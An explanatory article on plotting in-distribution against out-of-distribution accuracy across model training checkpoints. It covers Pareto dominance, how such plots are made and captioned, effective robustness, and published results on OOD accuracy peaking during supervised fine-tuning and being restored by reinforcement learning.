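# Plotting in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy across training checkpoints: what the Pareto front shows and what it does not

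## What do in-distribution, out-of-distribution and Pareto front mean?

Researchers who train a machine-learning model usually care about how well it does the job they are training it for and how well it does on other kinds of material. A checkpoint plot shows both. The researchers save copies of the model at intervals during training, test each copy on two sets of questions, and plot it as a point, with accuracy on the familiar material on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the unfamiliar material on the vertical axis. The points that no other point improves on form the Pareto front, a term from economics and engineering.

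### Training, testing and checkpoints

A model here is a program whose answers depend on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs an example through the model, compares the model's answer with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the two would be closer next time. It repeats this with more examples, often millions of times.

A model can do well on its training examples just by memorising them, so evaluators keep some examples out of training and use them only for testing, as a held-out test set. For decades, language researchers mostly made this set by splitting their data at random, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers. The only requirement was that no test example also be used for training.

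Language models typically go through at least two stages of training. During pretraining, the model learns to predict words in an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on something narrower, such as medical questions or school mathematics.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights at one moment of a training run. Saving one does not disturb the run, and researchers can load the copy later and test it like a finished model. Checkpoints from the same run are closely related because each is the previous one after further training. Researchers choose how often to save them. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested some of their image classifiers after every epoch, or full pass through the training examples. The whole project covered more than 3,000 models and 100,000 test-set evaluations.

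### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

Suppose someone trains a program to name the animal in a photograph, and every cow in the training photographs stands on an alpine pasture. Pasture photographs held out of training are in-distribution (ID) data, while photographs of cows on a beach are out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The "distribution" is the statistical source of the examples, which determines what kinds of picture appear, how often, and with which correct answers. ID accuracy is the share of correct answers on unseen examples from the same source as the training data, and OOD accuracy is the share on a test set from a different source, population or task.

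The beach cows are a real example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which introduced a dataset for testing animal recognition in new places. The paper shows the labels that a recognition system gave to three photographs. The system labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow", and for another seaside photograph they included "mammal" but nothing more specific.

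A fine-tuned model has been trained in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning, and ID here means "like the fine-tuning data". The OOD test may closely resemble text from pretraining, so a base model can easily score higher on the OOD test than on the ID one. Outsiders can't always check how close the resemblance is, because the developers of large models often keep their training data private. Hupkes and colleagues needed a separate category, "assumed shift", for the many studies that assume training and test data differ without verifying it.

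### Three kinds of shift

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) means only that the test data come from a different source than the training data, not how the two sources differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, stresses that generalising to OOD data is not a single problem. Three cases matter for checkpoint plots.

Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift if the correct answer for a given input stays the same. For example, the test photographs may show cows on beaches when no training photograph showed a beach, but the correct label is still "cow". In the usual notation, p(x) is how often each input x occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer y given that input. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not.

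In other cases the links between cues and answers change. For example, nine in ten of the grassy training photographs might show cows and nine in ten of the sandy ones camels, with the proportions reversed in the test photographs. The animals, backgrounds and labels are the same as in training, but the background now usually suggests the wrong animal. A program that relied on background alone would score 90% on ID data and 10% on OOD data, while one that relied on the animal's shape would do equally well on both.

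Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call the arrival of new kinds of input "diversity shift" and the change in cues "correlation shift", and they propose a measure for each that runs from 0 to 1. Both measures concern features z that do not themselves determine the answer, such as the background. Write p for probabilities in the training data and q for those in the test data. For a feature with a few distinct values, the measures come to:

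diversity shift = ½ × the sum of |p(z) − q(z)|, over values of z that occur in only one of the two datasets

correlation shift = ½ × the sum of √(p(z) × q(z)) × (the total change in answer probabilities given z), over values of z that occur in both

If half the cow and camel photographs in each set have grass and half have sand, the diversity shift is 0, because both backgrounds occur in both sets. For the correlation shift, each background has a weight of √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. On each background, the probability of "cow" changes by 0.8 between the sets and so does the probability of "camel", for a total change of 1.6. Multiplying this by the weight gives 0.8 per background, and the correlation shift is half the sum for the two backgrounds, (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.8. If all the training photographs had grass and all the test photographs had sand, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation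 shift would be 0.

Shifts in real datasets can be hard to see. ImageNet-V2 is a later re-creation of the test set for ImageNet, a standard image collection. The two look almost the same to people, yet Ye and colleagues estimated a non-trivial correlation shift between them. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) isolated diversity shift by cutting connected regions out of the interior of 40 tabular datasets and testing models on the missing regions.

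In the remaining case, the task itself changes. A model that learned to name animals now has to count them, or one fine-tuned on mathematics faces questions about law. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) separates the domain (what the inputs are and how often each occurs) from the task (which answers are available and what rule links them to inputs). When the task changes, one input can have two correct answers. Hupkes and colleagues point out that the same sentence might be labelled negative for sentiment and positive for toxicity. If nothing tells the model which task it faces, it is unclear what a good answer would be. Language models mostly avoid this problem because the instruction is part of the input, so it makes sense to test one on law after training it on mathematics.

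Papers name these shifts differently, so a study's definition is a safer guide than the term it uses. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y|x), whereas *From Approximation to Emergence* uses it only for a change in how common each answer is and calls a change in p(y|x) "concept shift". "Covariate shift" can also cover both the beach and the swapped backgrounds, since the rule for naming animals doesn't change in either case.

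### Dominance and the Pareto front

Write each checkpoint as a pair of percentages, ID accuracy first and OOD accuracy second. Point a dominates point b when

a_ID ≥ b_ID and a_OOD ≥ b_OOD, with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

In words, a is at least as good on both axes and better on one. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, give the same definition for any number of goals, but their inequalities point the other way because they minimise quantities such as costs. The Pareto front is the set of plotted points that no other plotted point dominates.

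Here is a small invented run, with a base model and five checkpoints from its fine-tuning.

| Point | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Which points dominate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 60 | Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 55 | 64 | None |
| Checkpoint 2 | 66 | 62 | Checkpoint 3 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 72 | 63 | None |
| Checkpoint 4 | 75 | 57 | None |
| Checkpoint 5 | 74 | 55 | Checkpoint 4 |

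The front is checkpoints 1, 3 and 4. When no two points tie, you can find it by going from the highest ID accuracy to the lowest and keeping every point whose OOD accuracy exceeds all those before it. In that order, the OOD accuracies are 57 (checkpoint 4), 55 (checkpoint 5), 63 (checkpoint 3), 62 (checkpoint 2), 64 (checkpoint 1) and 60 (the base model). Checkpoint 4 is kept because it comes first, and checkpoints 3 and 1 are kept because each exceeds all the earlier values.

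Checkpoint 5 has the second-highest ID accuracy of the six, but it is not on the front because checkpoint 4 is slightly better on both axes, by one percentage point (pp) on ID data and two on OOD data. Checkpoint 1 has the second-lowest ID accuracy but is on the front because no other checkpoint exceeds its 64% OOD accuracy. Barring ties, the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on either axis is always on the front, however low its accuracy on the other.

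Dominance also leaves many pairs of checkpoints unranked. Checkpoint 3 has higher OOD accuracy than checkpoint 4 but lower ID accuracy, so neither dominates the other, and choosing between them requires deciding how much each kind of accuracy matters. The same is true of any two distinct points on a Pareto front, so OOD accuracy always falls as ID accuracy rises along the front.

The idea of a Pareto front comes from welfare economics. In 1906, before the mathematics of optimisation existed, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto described a state of society from which every small move would please some people and hurt others. *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization* (Ehrgott, 2012) traces the idea's later history. In 1951 the economist T. C. Koopmans, who studied production, defined a possible output as efficient if no other possible output offers more of something without less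 of anything else. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker brought this idea into the mathematics of optimising several functions the same year. None of the three mentioned Pareto in that work. The economist I. M. D. Little had written of a Pareto "optimum" in 1950, but the earliest optimisation articles in which Ehrgott found the phrase date from 1970. A checkpoint plot applies the idea to accuracy on two test sets instead of the satisfaction of different people.

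### Trajectory, front and attainable set

A run's trajectory is its path through all checkpoints in training order. In the invented run, it goes from the base model through checkpoints 1 to 5, with OOD accuracies of 60, 64, 62, 63, 57 and 55. The front keeps only three of these points, those at 64, 63 and 57. Someone who saw only the front would think OOD accuracy declined steadily, and would miss the 4 pp gain at the start and the dip at checkpoint 2. A line between neighbouring points on the front is only a drawing aid and does not mean that a model exists with the accuracies halfway along it.

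Koopmans's word "possible" matters because, in optimisation theory, the Pareto front lies on the boundary of the attainable set. *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering* (Marler and Arora, 2004) describes this set as all the combinations of results that permissible designs produce. For checkpoint plots, it is every pair of ID and OOD accuracy that some model could reach, whether or not anyone has trained that model. Nobody knows how to draw that set, so researchers draw the front of the models they saved and call that the Pareto front too.

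The front of the plotted checkpoints can lie far from the front of all attainable accuracy pairs. Suppose a second run, with a different learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights), produces a checkpoint at (73, 64). That pair was attainable before the second run, but the first run's plot didn't include it. The new checkpoint dominates checkpoints 1 and 3, so the front of the combined plot shrinks to the new checkpoint and checkpoint 4.

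### What people conclude from the plot

People commonly draw three conclusions from a plot like this. One is that there is a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. Between checkpoints 3 and 4, the model gains 3 pp of ID accuracy and loses 6 pp of OOD accuracy, so it is natural to say that it traded one for the other. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) reason this way in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They plotted both accuracies for every epoch of many runs, marked the epochs with the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in each run, and found a clear trade-off on some datasets.

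People also conclude that one training method is better than another. They plot the checkpoints of both methods on the same axes and look for the front that lies further up and to the right, or they compare effective robustness. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which its OOD accuracy exceeds what a trend fitted to reference models predicts from its ID accuracy.

Finally, they conclude that some point on the front is optimal. Checkpoint 3 looks like the obvious model to keep because its OOD accuracy is 1 pp lower than checkpoint 1's and its ID accuracy is 17 pp higher.

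## How is a checkpoint plot made?

Whether a checkpoint lands on the Pareto front depends on the model and on when researchers save checkpoints, what data they test them on, how they score the answers and how they handle repeated runs. Published plots often lack some of this information, so two plots that look alike can mean different things.

### Saving checkpoints and choosing the tests

The researchers first choose the base model, the training examples, the number of steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights), the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and how often to save a copy of the model. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained language models for 249, 252 or 756 steps and saved a copy every 25 steps and at the end, which gave 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints per run. Across their main set of 75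 runs, the median gap in accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points.

A long interval between saves can hide a rise and fall in accuracy. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied models that match photographs with text. In one run on bird photographs, the model's ability to match written descriptions to kinds of bird that were not in its training data peaked around epoch 20, whereas its accuracy at naming the birds in the training data peaked at epoch 60. Saving only at epochs 30 and 60 would have missed the earlier peak.

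The timing of the first save also matters. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, found that some image classifiers lost a lot of OOD accuracy early in fine-tuning. If the first checkpoint is saved after such a drop, the plot jumps from the base model to a much lower point, with no points in between.

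The next step is to choose the two test sets. The ID test has to exclude both the training examples and near-copies of them. Chang and colleagues trained on mathematics questions that included several variants of the same original, so they kept all the variants of a question together, either in the training data or in the held-out data. Both tests must stay the same for every checkpoint, because otherwise a point could move just because the questions changed.

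### Scoring every checkpoint the same way

The prompts and the scoring method must also stay the same. Chang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely next word or word fragment, so its answers are not random. They also converted all answers to a standard form before comparing them with the correct ones.

A point can move in a different direction depending on what the prompt asks for. Onda and colleagues tested six pretrained models on matching photographs to class names and to descriptions that left out the name, then fine-tuned them on text that mixed the two. Median accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.8% with names but fell from 29.9% to 28.1% with descriptions. The models would therefore appear to improve on a plot based on names and to get slightly worse on one based on descriptions.

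The scoring rule matters just as much. Some researchers plot loss or perplexity instead of accuracy. The usual loss for a question with a fixed set of answers is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and lower is better for both. Here are two invented checkpoints answering ten questions with two options each.

| Checkpoint | Probability given to the correct answer | Accuracy | Average loss | Perplexity |
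|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on six questions, 0.4 on four | 60% | 0.67 | 1.96 |
| B | 0.99 on seven questions, 0.01 on three | 70% | 1.39 | 4.01 |

Checkpoint B gets more answers right, but its perplexity is twice as high because it is very confident in its three wrong answers.

In real runs, loss and perplexity can rank checkpoints differently from accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reports that perplexity tracked performance closely on ID data, with a correlation of −0.94, but the checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy had one of the worst OOD perplexities. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in models trained on an arithmetic card game. Between checkpoints 50 and 140, OOD loss and OOD accuracy both rose. The paper attributes this to the models getting worse at applying the OOD rule for the values of the face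 cards, but better at the arithmetic when they did read the cards correctly.

### Adding the base model, the seeds and the front

The base model goes through the same tests, and its scores are the starting point of the trajectory. In the bird experiment, fine-tuning on names alone briefly raised the model's accuracy at matching descriptions to unfamiliar birds from about 13.9% to more than 15%. The gain had essentially disappeared by the checkpoint that was best at naming the training birds, so someone who tested only that checkpoint would think fine-tuning had never helped. Without the base model's score, a reader who saw the peak and the decline might think the model had lost something it knew before fine-tuning, rather than something it learned during fine-tuning.

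Researchers should also repeat the run with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Chang and colleagues used three seeds for most of their set-ups. Averaging the runs at each step gives a smoother path, but the averaged points may not match any actual model. If one run reaches (70, 60) and another (74, 50), with ID accuracy first, their average is (72, 55), though neither run produced a model with those accuracies.

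Averaging can also hide a pattern among the seeds. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) reports on five runs, differing only in their seeds, of an object detector, a program that finds and labels things in pictures. Their scores on the fine-tuning task spanned 1.54 points and their coverage of held-out objects spanned 2.25 points, and the run with the highest task score had the lowest coverage. Plotting each seed separately would show this. But a front drawn through the pooled points of many seeds will tend to include scores that are high by luck, since each test has a limited number of questions.

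The last step is to remove the dominated points and mark the rest as the front. It helps to draw the trajectory as well. Published plots sometimes show a different kind of line. For example, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) fitted an exponential curve to every model within 2 accuracy points of the front. Such a curve summarises the better models, including some dominated ones, so it is neither a trajectory nor a strict front.

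### A worked case: PrefixMemory-Tuning

In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used checkpoint plots to support a new fine-tuning method. They started from two language models already trained to follow instructions, LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each training set, they drew one random example per class.

| Source | Task | Training examples | Times each example is used |
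|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | Answer a question about dates by choosing among 6 options | 6 | about 1,333 |
| GoEmotions | Label a Reddit comment with one of 27 emotions or "neutral" | 28 | about 286 |
| DBpedia | Sort a Wikipedia abstract into one of 14 classes | 14 | about 571 |

The last column follows from the training settings. Each run lasted 4,000 steps with two examples per step, so it drew 8,000 times from the same six examples. The learning rate stayed at 0.00002 throughout.

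The horizontal axis of each plot is accuracy on held-out questions from the training task. The vertical axis is accuracy on Banking77, a collection of customer-service queries to a bank. The model has to pick the intent of each query from 77 listed in the prompt, so random guessing would score about 1.3%. None of the models trained on Banking77, and it is a different task from all three training tasks, but this doesn't settle whether it is a fair out-of-distribution test.

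Wang and colleagues compared five ways of adapting a model:

- Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights.
- LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices whose product is added to them.
- Prefix-Tuning also leaves the weights alone and trains a set of vectors, 32 in this case, that sit in front of the input at every layer like extra words.
- In-context learning involves no training: the examples simply go into the prompt.
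- PrefixMemory-Tuning, the new method, replaces the prefix with a trained matrix that works alongside the model's attention mechanism.

Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different words of the input. It does so by a weighted average, and in Prefix-Tuning the prefix takes a share α of the total weight:

Prefix-Tuning: output = (1 − α) × input part + α × prefix part

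A long prefix therefore drowns out the input, and a long input drowns out the prefix. The new method adds its contribution separately:

PrefixMemory-Tuning: output = input part + φ(q)M

Here q is a vector computed from the current word, φ is a fixed function and M is the trained matrix. The input part keeps its full weight however large M's contribution becomes, so the prefix and input no longer compete. That competition is different from a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy.

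Wang and colleagues rely on the plots for that second trade-off. They drew one for each model and training task, with a point for each checkpoint and a colour for each method. They write that their method "avoids this trade-off", citing the fact that its checkpoints lie on or near the Pareto front. In an earlier version of the paper, where the method was called Prefix-Tuning+, they concluded from its place on the front that it achieves "an optimal balance".

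A place on the front is weaker evidence than this suggests. On the BigBench task, PrefixMemory-Tuning reached 71.2% with LLaMA2 and 76.6% with Qwen2.5, ahead of full fine-tuning, LoRA and Prefix-Tuning. If the plotted checkpoints rank the same way, the new method must have a point on the front of both plots, because the front always includes the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy. For GoEmotions and DBpedia, the claim in the paper's appendix is only that the method is frequently near the front, and another checkpoint dominates any point that is near the front but not on it.

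To show that a method avoids the trade-off, the researchers would have to compare its checkpoints with the base model. Suppose the base model starts at (30, 60), a rival method takes it to (70, 40) and the new method takes it to (75, 45). The new method's checkpoint dominates the rival's and is on the front, but the model has lost 15 pp of OOD accuracy. The captions and the discussion of the plots don't give the base model's position, the saving interval or the order of the checkpoints, so a reader can't follow a run from its start.

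Wang and colleagues averaged ID accuracy over five rounds, each with newly drawn examples, but they don't state whether they averaged OOD accuracy in the same way or whether the plotted points are averages. In one passage they call the rounds independent, but in another they describe a training set that grows from round to round. If the plotted runs used the larger sets, the repetition counts in the table above would be lower. They don't mention error bars on the plots.

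The paper gives a single learning rate and reports no separate search for the best rate for each rival method, which limits any comparison between them. Wang and colleagues did try several sizes of LoRA. They state that they set its rank, which controls the number of trained weights, to 64 to roughly match their own method. But by their own counts for LLaMA2, rank 32 is the closer match, with 16.78 million parameters against 16.91 million for PrefixMemory-Tuning and 33.55 million for LoRA at rank 64. The LoRA accuracies in the main results are also the ones the appendix lists for rank 32. It is unclear which rank the plots use.

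### What one point stands for

Each point in the PrefixMemory-Tuning plots is a checkpoint. The same is true in Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, although the axes there are accuracy and efficiency in using tools such as a search engine. These plots can show how the balance between two goals changes during training, and whether stopping earlier would have given a better one. A line through successive checkpoints is a trajectory unless the dominated points have been removed, although Li and colleagues call their curves Pareto frontiers. One run per method shows only how that method performed with one set of settings.

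In some other plots, each point is a finished training run instead of a checkpoint. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, and dozens by reinforcement learning, in which a score for the model's own answers guides the training. Each model had its own hyperparameters and contributed one point, with accuracy on the new task on one axis and accuracy on earlier tasks on the other. This kind of plot can show how much earlier ability each method preserves at a given level of new skill, across the settings tried, but not when during training the losses happened.

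The shape of such a front depends on which settings researchers try. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) varied the learning rate for full fine-tuning, but for LoRA it varied the rank, a scaling factor and which matrices to adapt. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), learning rates that scored within 3 percentage points of the best on the new task caused very different amounts of forgetting. On some tasks, some of these rates lowered scores on earlier tasks by more than 12 points. Researchers who tried only one of these rates could find that the same method forgets a little or a lot, depending on the rate they chose.

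A point can also stand for a method paired with a dataset. For each method, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on each of eight ImageNet variants in turn and tested them on the other seven. They tabulated the average change in accuracy from the pretrained model. With ordinary fine-tuning, one classifier lost 4.0 pp on average after training on ImageNet-A and gained 5.9 pp after training on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded images. Results like these can show whether a method preserves OOD accuracy across many training tasks or only on a favourable one.

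They would make a poor Pareto plot, though. If the horizontal axis is accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset, it measures something different for each dataset, so a point from ImageNet-C dominating one from ImageNet-A means little. The training settings also still matter. For a classifier pretrained on two billion images, Hwang and colleagues found an average loss of 38.1 pp with their standard settings, but only 4.8 pp with a different training algorithm and a lower learning rate.

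### What the caption should state

A reader can interpret the plot if the caption, or the text beside it, gives:

- what one point stands for, and which points the researchers used to find the front
- the base model, the training data and the settings tried for each method
- the steps at which they saved checkpoints, with the training order marked
- both test sets, with the number of questions, the prompt and the scoring rule
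- the base model's position on both axes
- the number of seeds, whether each axis shows an average, and what any error bars represent
- whether the line is a trajectory, the front itself or a fitted curve

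## What paths do models follow during training?

During a training run, ID and OOD accuracy can rise together until the end, or OOD accuracy can start to fall while ID accuracy keeps rising. Early studies compared finished models and found that those with higher ID accuracy nearly always had higher OOD accuracy too. Later studies of checkpoints found that only some runs fit this pattern.

### The straight line across finished models

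In theory, OOD accuracy should be hard to predict from ID accuracy. The known formulas only limit how far apart the two can be, and the limit is loose unless the two data sources are very similar. Extending earlier work on re-created test sets, Miller and colleagues trained many kinds of model on the same data, from simple methods that copy the label of the most similar training example to large neural networks. They plotted each model's two accuracies and found a much more regular relationship than theory would suggest.

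The points lay close to a straight line once both axes were rescaled. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a trend that covers very weak and very strong models has to bend near the ends. A rescaling such as the logit removes those limits:

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

Here a is accuracy as a fraction. The function maps 50% to 0, 90% to 2.2 and 99% to 4.6. Miller and colleagues used a similar function, the probit. They trained 1,060 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on CIFAR-10.2, a later re-creation of it. A straight line through the rescaled accuracies accounted for 99.7% of the variation in OOD accuracy. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, the figure was 99.6%.

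The checkpoints that Miller and colleagues saved after every epoch also stayed on the line, as did models with other hyperparameters or less training data. Further training therefore moved a model up and to the right along the line. The Pareto front of such a run contains only its best checkpoint, which dominates all the others.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens, in which the examples of two classes form two round clouds of points. The shift to OOD data multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and nudges the centres in a random direction. When each example has a great many features, the nudge hardly matters, and the probit of a linear classifier's OOD accuracy is about α/γ times the probit of its ID accuracy. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an ID accuracy of 84.1% would correspond to an OOD accuracy of about 75.8%, and 97.7% to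 about 91.9%. The argument fails if the classifier was built with some information about the direction of the nudge, which pretraining on other data could provide.

The line also fails to fit some real data. In Camelyon17, models have to detect breast cancer in tissue images, and the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the spread.

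### Effective robustness

Researchers use lines like this one to measure effective robustness, which is a model's OOD accuracy minus the value the line predicts. Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed the measure in 2020.

For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted this line to a set of reference models:

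logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ID accuracy) − 0.4896

For a checkpoint with 70% ID accuracy, the logit of 0.7 is 0.847. Multiplying by 0.9225 and subtracting 0.4896 gives 0.292, which converts back to a predicted OOD accuracy of about 57.2%. If the checkpoint actually scores 60%, its effective robustness is about 2.8 percentage points. Of the 204 finished ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, only a handful had any effective robustness.

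A model can have high effective robustness without being good or having learned anything unusual. Andreassen and colleagues point out that mixing a strong classifier with a weak one produces effective robustness automatically. On their line for CIFAR-10 and its re-creation CIFAR-10.1, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy gets about 87.8% on the OOD test. If it classifies half of the pictures and the rest are guessed at random among the ten classes, accuracy falls to 52.5% ID and 48.9% OOD. The line predicts only 40.4% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so the mixture has 8.5 pp of effective robustness, even though it is far worse than the original classifier on both tests.

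### Robustness that fades while accuracy rises

Andreassen and colleagues studied how effective robustness changes during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six standard ImageNet-pretrained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-10.1 as the OOD test. They also fine-tuned a family of larger models, called Big Transfer, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Some of these had been pretrained on JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million images. The team tested every model after each epoch.

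The pretrained models started with almost no effective robustness, gained it until it peaked, then lost it towards the end of training. Models that started from random weights never had a significant amount. Larger models and larger, more varied pretraining datasets generally gave higher peaks.

Effective robustness faded while both accuracies were still rising, because OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the line predicts for the gain in ID accuracy. Suppose the checkpoint at (70, 60) trains further and reaches (80, 68.8). The line predicts 68.8% OOD accuracy at 80% ID accuracy, so the model's effective robustness has dropped from 2.8 pp to zero, even though its OOD accuracy has risen by 8.8 pp. The later checkpoint dominates the earlier one when the axes are ID and OOD accuracy, but if effective robustness replaced OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, neither would dominate and the plot would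 seem to show a trade-off.

Part of the rise and fall in effective robustness comes from the measure itself. By the fitted line, a model equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 would have an effective robustness of 2.5 pp at 10% accuracy, 12.0 pp at 50% and 7.7 pp at 90%, so even this ideal model would show a peak in the middle. When Andreassen and colleagues expressed each model's effective robustness as a share of this ideal value, the peak disappeared and the curves mostly declined from early on, so the decline is real but the earlier rise is largely an artefact.

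None of the methods tried for keeping effective robustness at high accuracy worked. One method, replay, mixes pretraining examples into fine-tuning to help the model retain what it learned before. Without replay, a small network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With replay, it still had 63% on ImageNet at the end of fine-tuning, but its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 still faded. Replay would therefore look like a clear success if the plot's vertical axis showed ImageNet accuracy, but a failure if it showed CIFAR-10.1 accuracy.

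Andreassen and colleagues also tried penalising changes to the pretrained final layer, which didn't help. Fine-tuning on harder examples raised effective robustness but lowered ID accuracy. Training only the final layer produced much the same rise and fall as training the whole network, so overwritten weights in the earlier layers can't be the whole explanation.

These classifiers had little OOD accuracy to lose at the start. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 normally begins with a new, random final layer, so the first point of the trajectory is near 10% on both axes and almost any learning raises both accuracies. A pretrained language model, however, can usually answer many of the OOD questions before fine-tuning.

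### An early peak in language models

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports that OOD accuracy can peak early in SFT and then fall while ID accuracy keeps rising. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports the same pattern and covers more tasks and checkpoints. The two papers come from overlapping teams and share some results, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

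Both papers use the arithmetic card game, in which the model gets four playing cards and has to combine their values into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test, where the prompt states the new rule. The later paper adds two tasks. In one, the model learns to give directions by compass point and is tested on using left and right. In the other, it learns to compute the rank of a matrix and is tested on computing a determinant. The models are LLaMA-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

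Jin and colleagues report these OOD accuracies for the card game. The counts in brackets assume the test had 234 questions, as described in the later paper, and the percentages are consistent with that number.

| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 17.52% (41 correct) | 8.97% (21) | 15.38% (36) |
| Qwen | 19.67% (46) | 17.09% (40) | 19.66% (46) |

LLaMA lost about half of its peak OOD accuracy, which is hard to attribute to chance. Qwen answered six fewer of the 234 questions correctly, a drop that chance could easily explain. Jin and colleagues write that RL restored up to 85% of LLaMA's loss, but by these figures it restored 15 of the 20 lost correct answers, or 75%.

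Much of LLaMA's early rise in OOD accuracy came from learning the required answer format. At checkpoint 10, about 80% of its steps broke that format and its OOD accuracy was zero. By checkpoint 50, the format errors had almost vanished and OOD accuracy was 12.4%, compared with a peak of 17.5% at checkpoint 140. The paper attributes the decline after the peak to the model specialising in the training rule.

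Calling the peak early is more accurate for the card game than for the other two tasks. In the card game, LLaMA peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and Qwen at 120 of 800. On the other two tasks, LLaMA peaked at checkpoints 45 of 60 and 50 of 140, and Qwen at 95 of 100 and 650 of 800. Three of the six peaks came at least three-quarters of the way through SFT.

The height of a peak is also uncertain when researchers find it by picking the best test score. Chang and colleagues split their test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 pp more accurate on the half used to pick it, but only 0.05 pp more accurate on the other half. An error of that size wouldn't explain LLaMA's loss, but it could account for a good part of Qwen's.

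### What RL recovers

Earlier work compared the end of SFT with the end of RL and concluded that SFT memorises while RL generalises. But tests of the checkpoints in between show that RL often only restores OOD accuracy that the model had earlier in SFT. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* includes a full set of results for Qwen on the card game, in which the team started a separate RL run from each of 16 SFT checkpoints. Here are the results for six of those checkpoints, in per cent.

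| SFT checkpoint | ID accuracy before RL | OOD accuracy before RL | OOD accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.09 | 19.67 | 16.67 |
| 500 | 32.05 | 15.38 | 18.38 |
| 800 | 46.58 | 14.10 | 19.67 |
| 900 | 47.86 | 11.97 | 14.96 |
| 1,300 | 60.70 | 17.95 | 8.55 |
| 1,600 | 67.52 | 12.82 | 9.83 |

Starting RL from any SFT checkpoint between 400 and 1,100 raised OOD accuracy, while starting from any earlier or later one lowered it. The best result after RL was 19.67%, the same as the best SFT score. OOD accuracy declined unevenly during SFT, falling to 11.97% at checkpoint 900 and recovering to 17.95% by checkpoint 1,300, within four questions of the peak.

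According to the paper, RL is useful only within a limited range because it learns by comparing better answers with worse ones, and it has little to compare when nearly all of a model's answers are right or nearly all are wrong. For LLaMA, the paper gives that range as roughly 40% to 80% ID accuracy. Qwen doesn't fit those numbers, since RL already helped it at 32% and harmed it at 61%.

RL generally doesn't outperform the best SFT checkpoint, but there are exceptions. On an instruction-following test, Qwen scored 63% at the SFT checkpoint chosen for its OOD accuracy, 67% at the end of SFT and 70% after RL. The comparison also somewhat favours SFT, because it uses the highest of many SFT scores but only the final score from an RL run.

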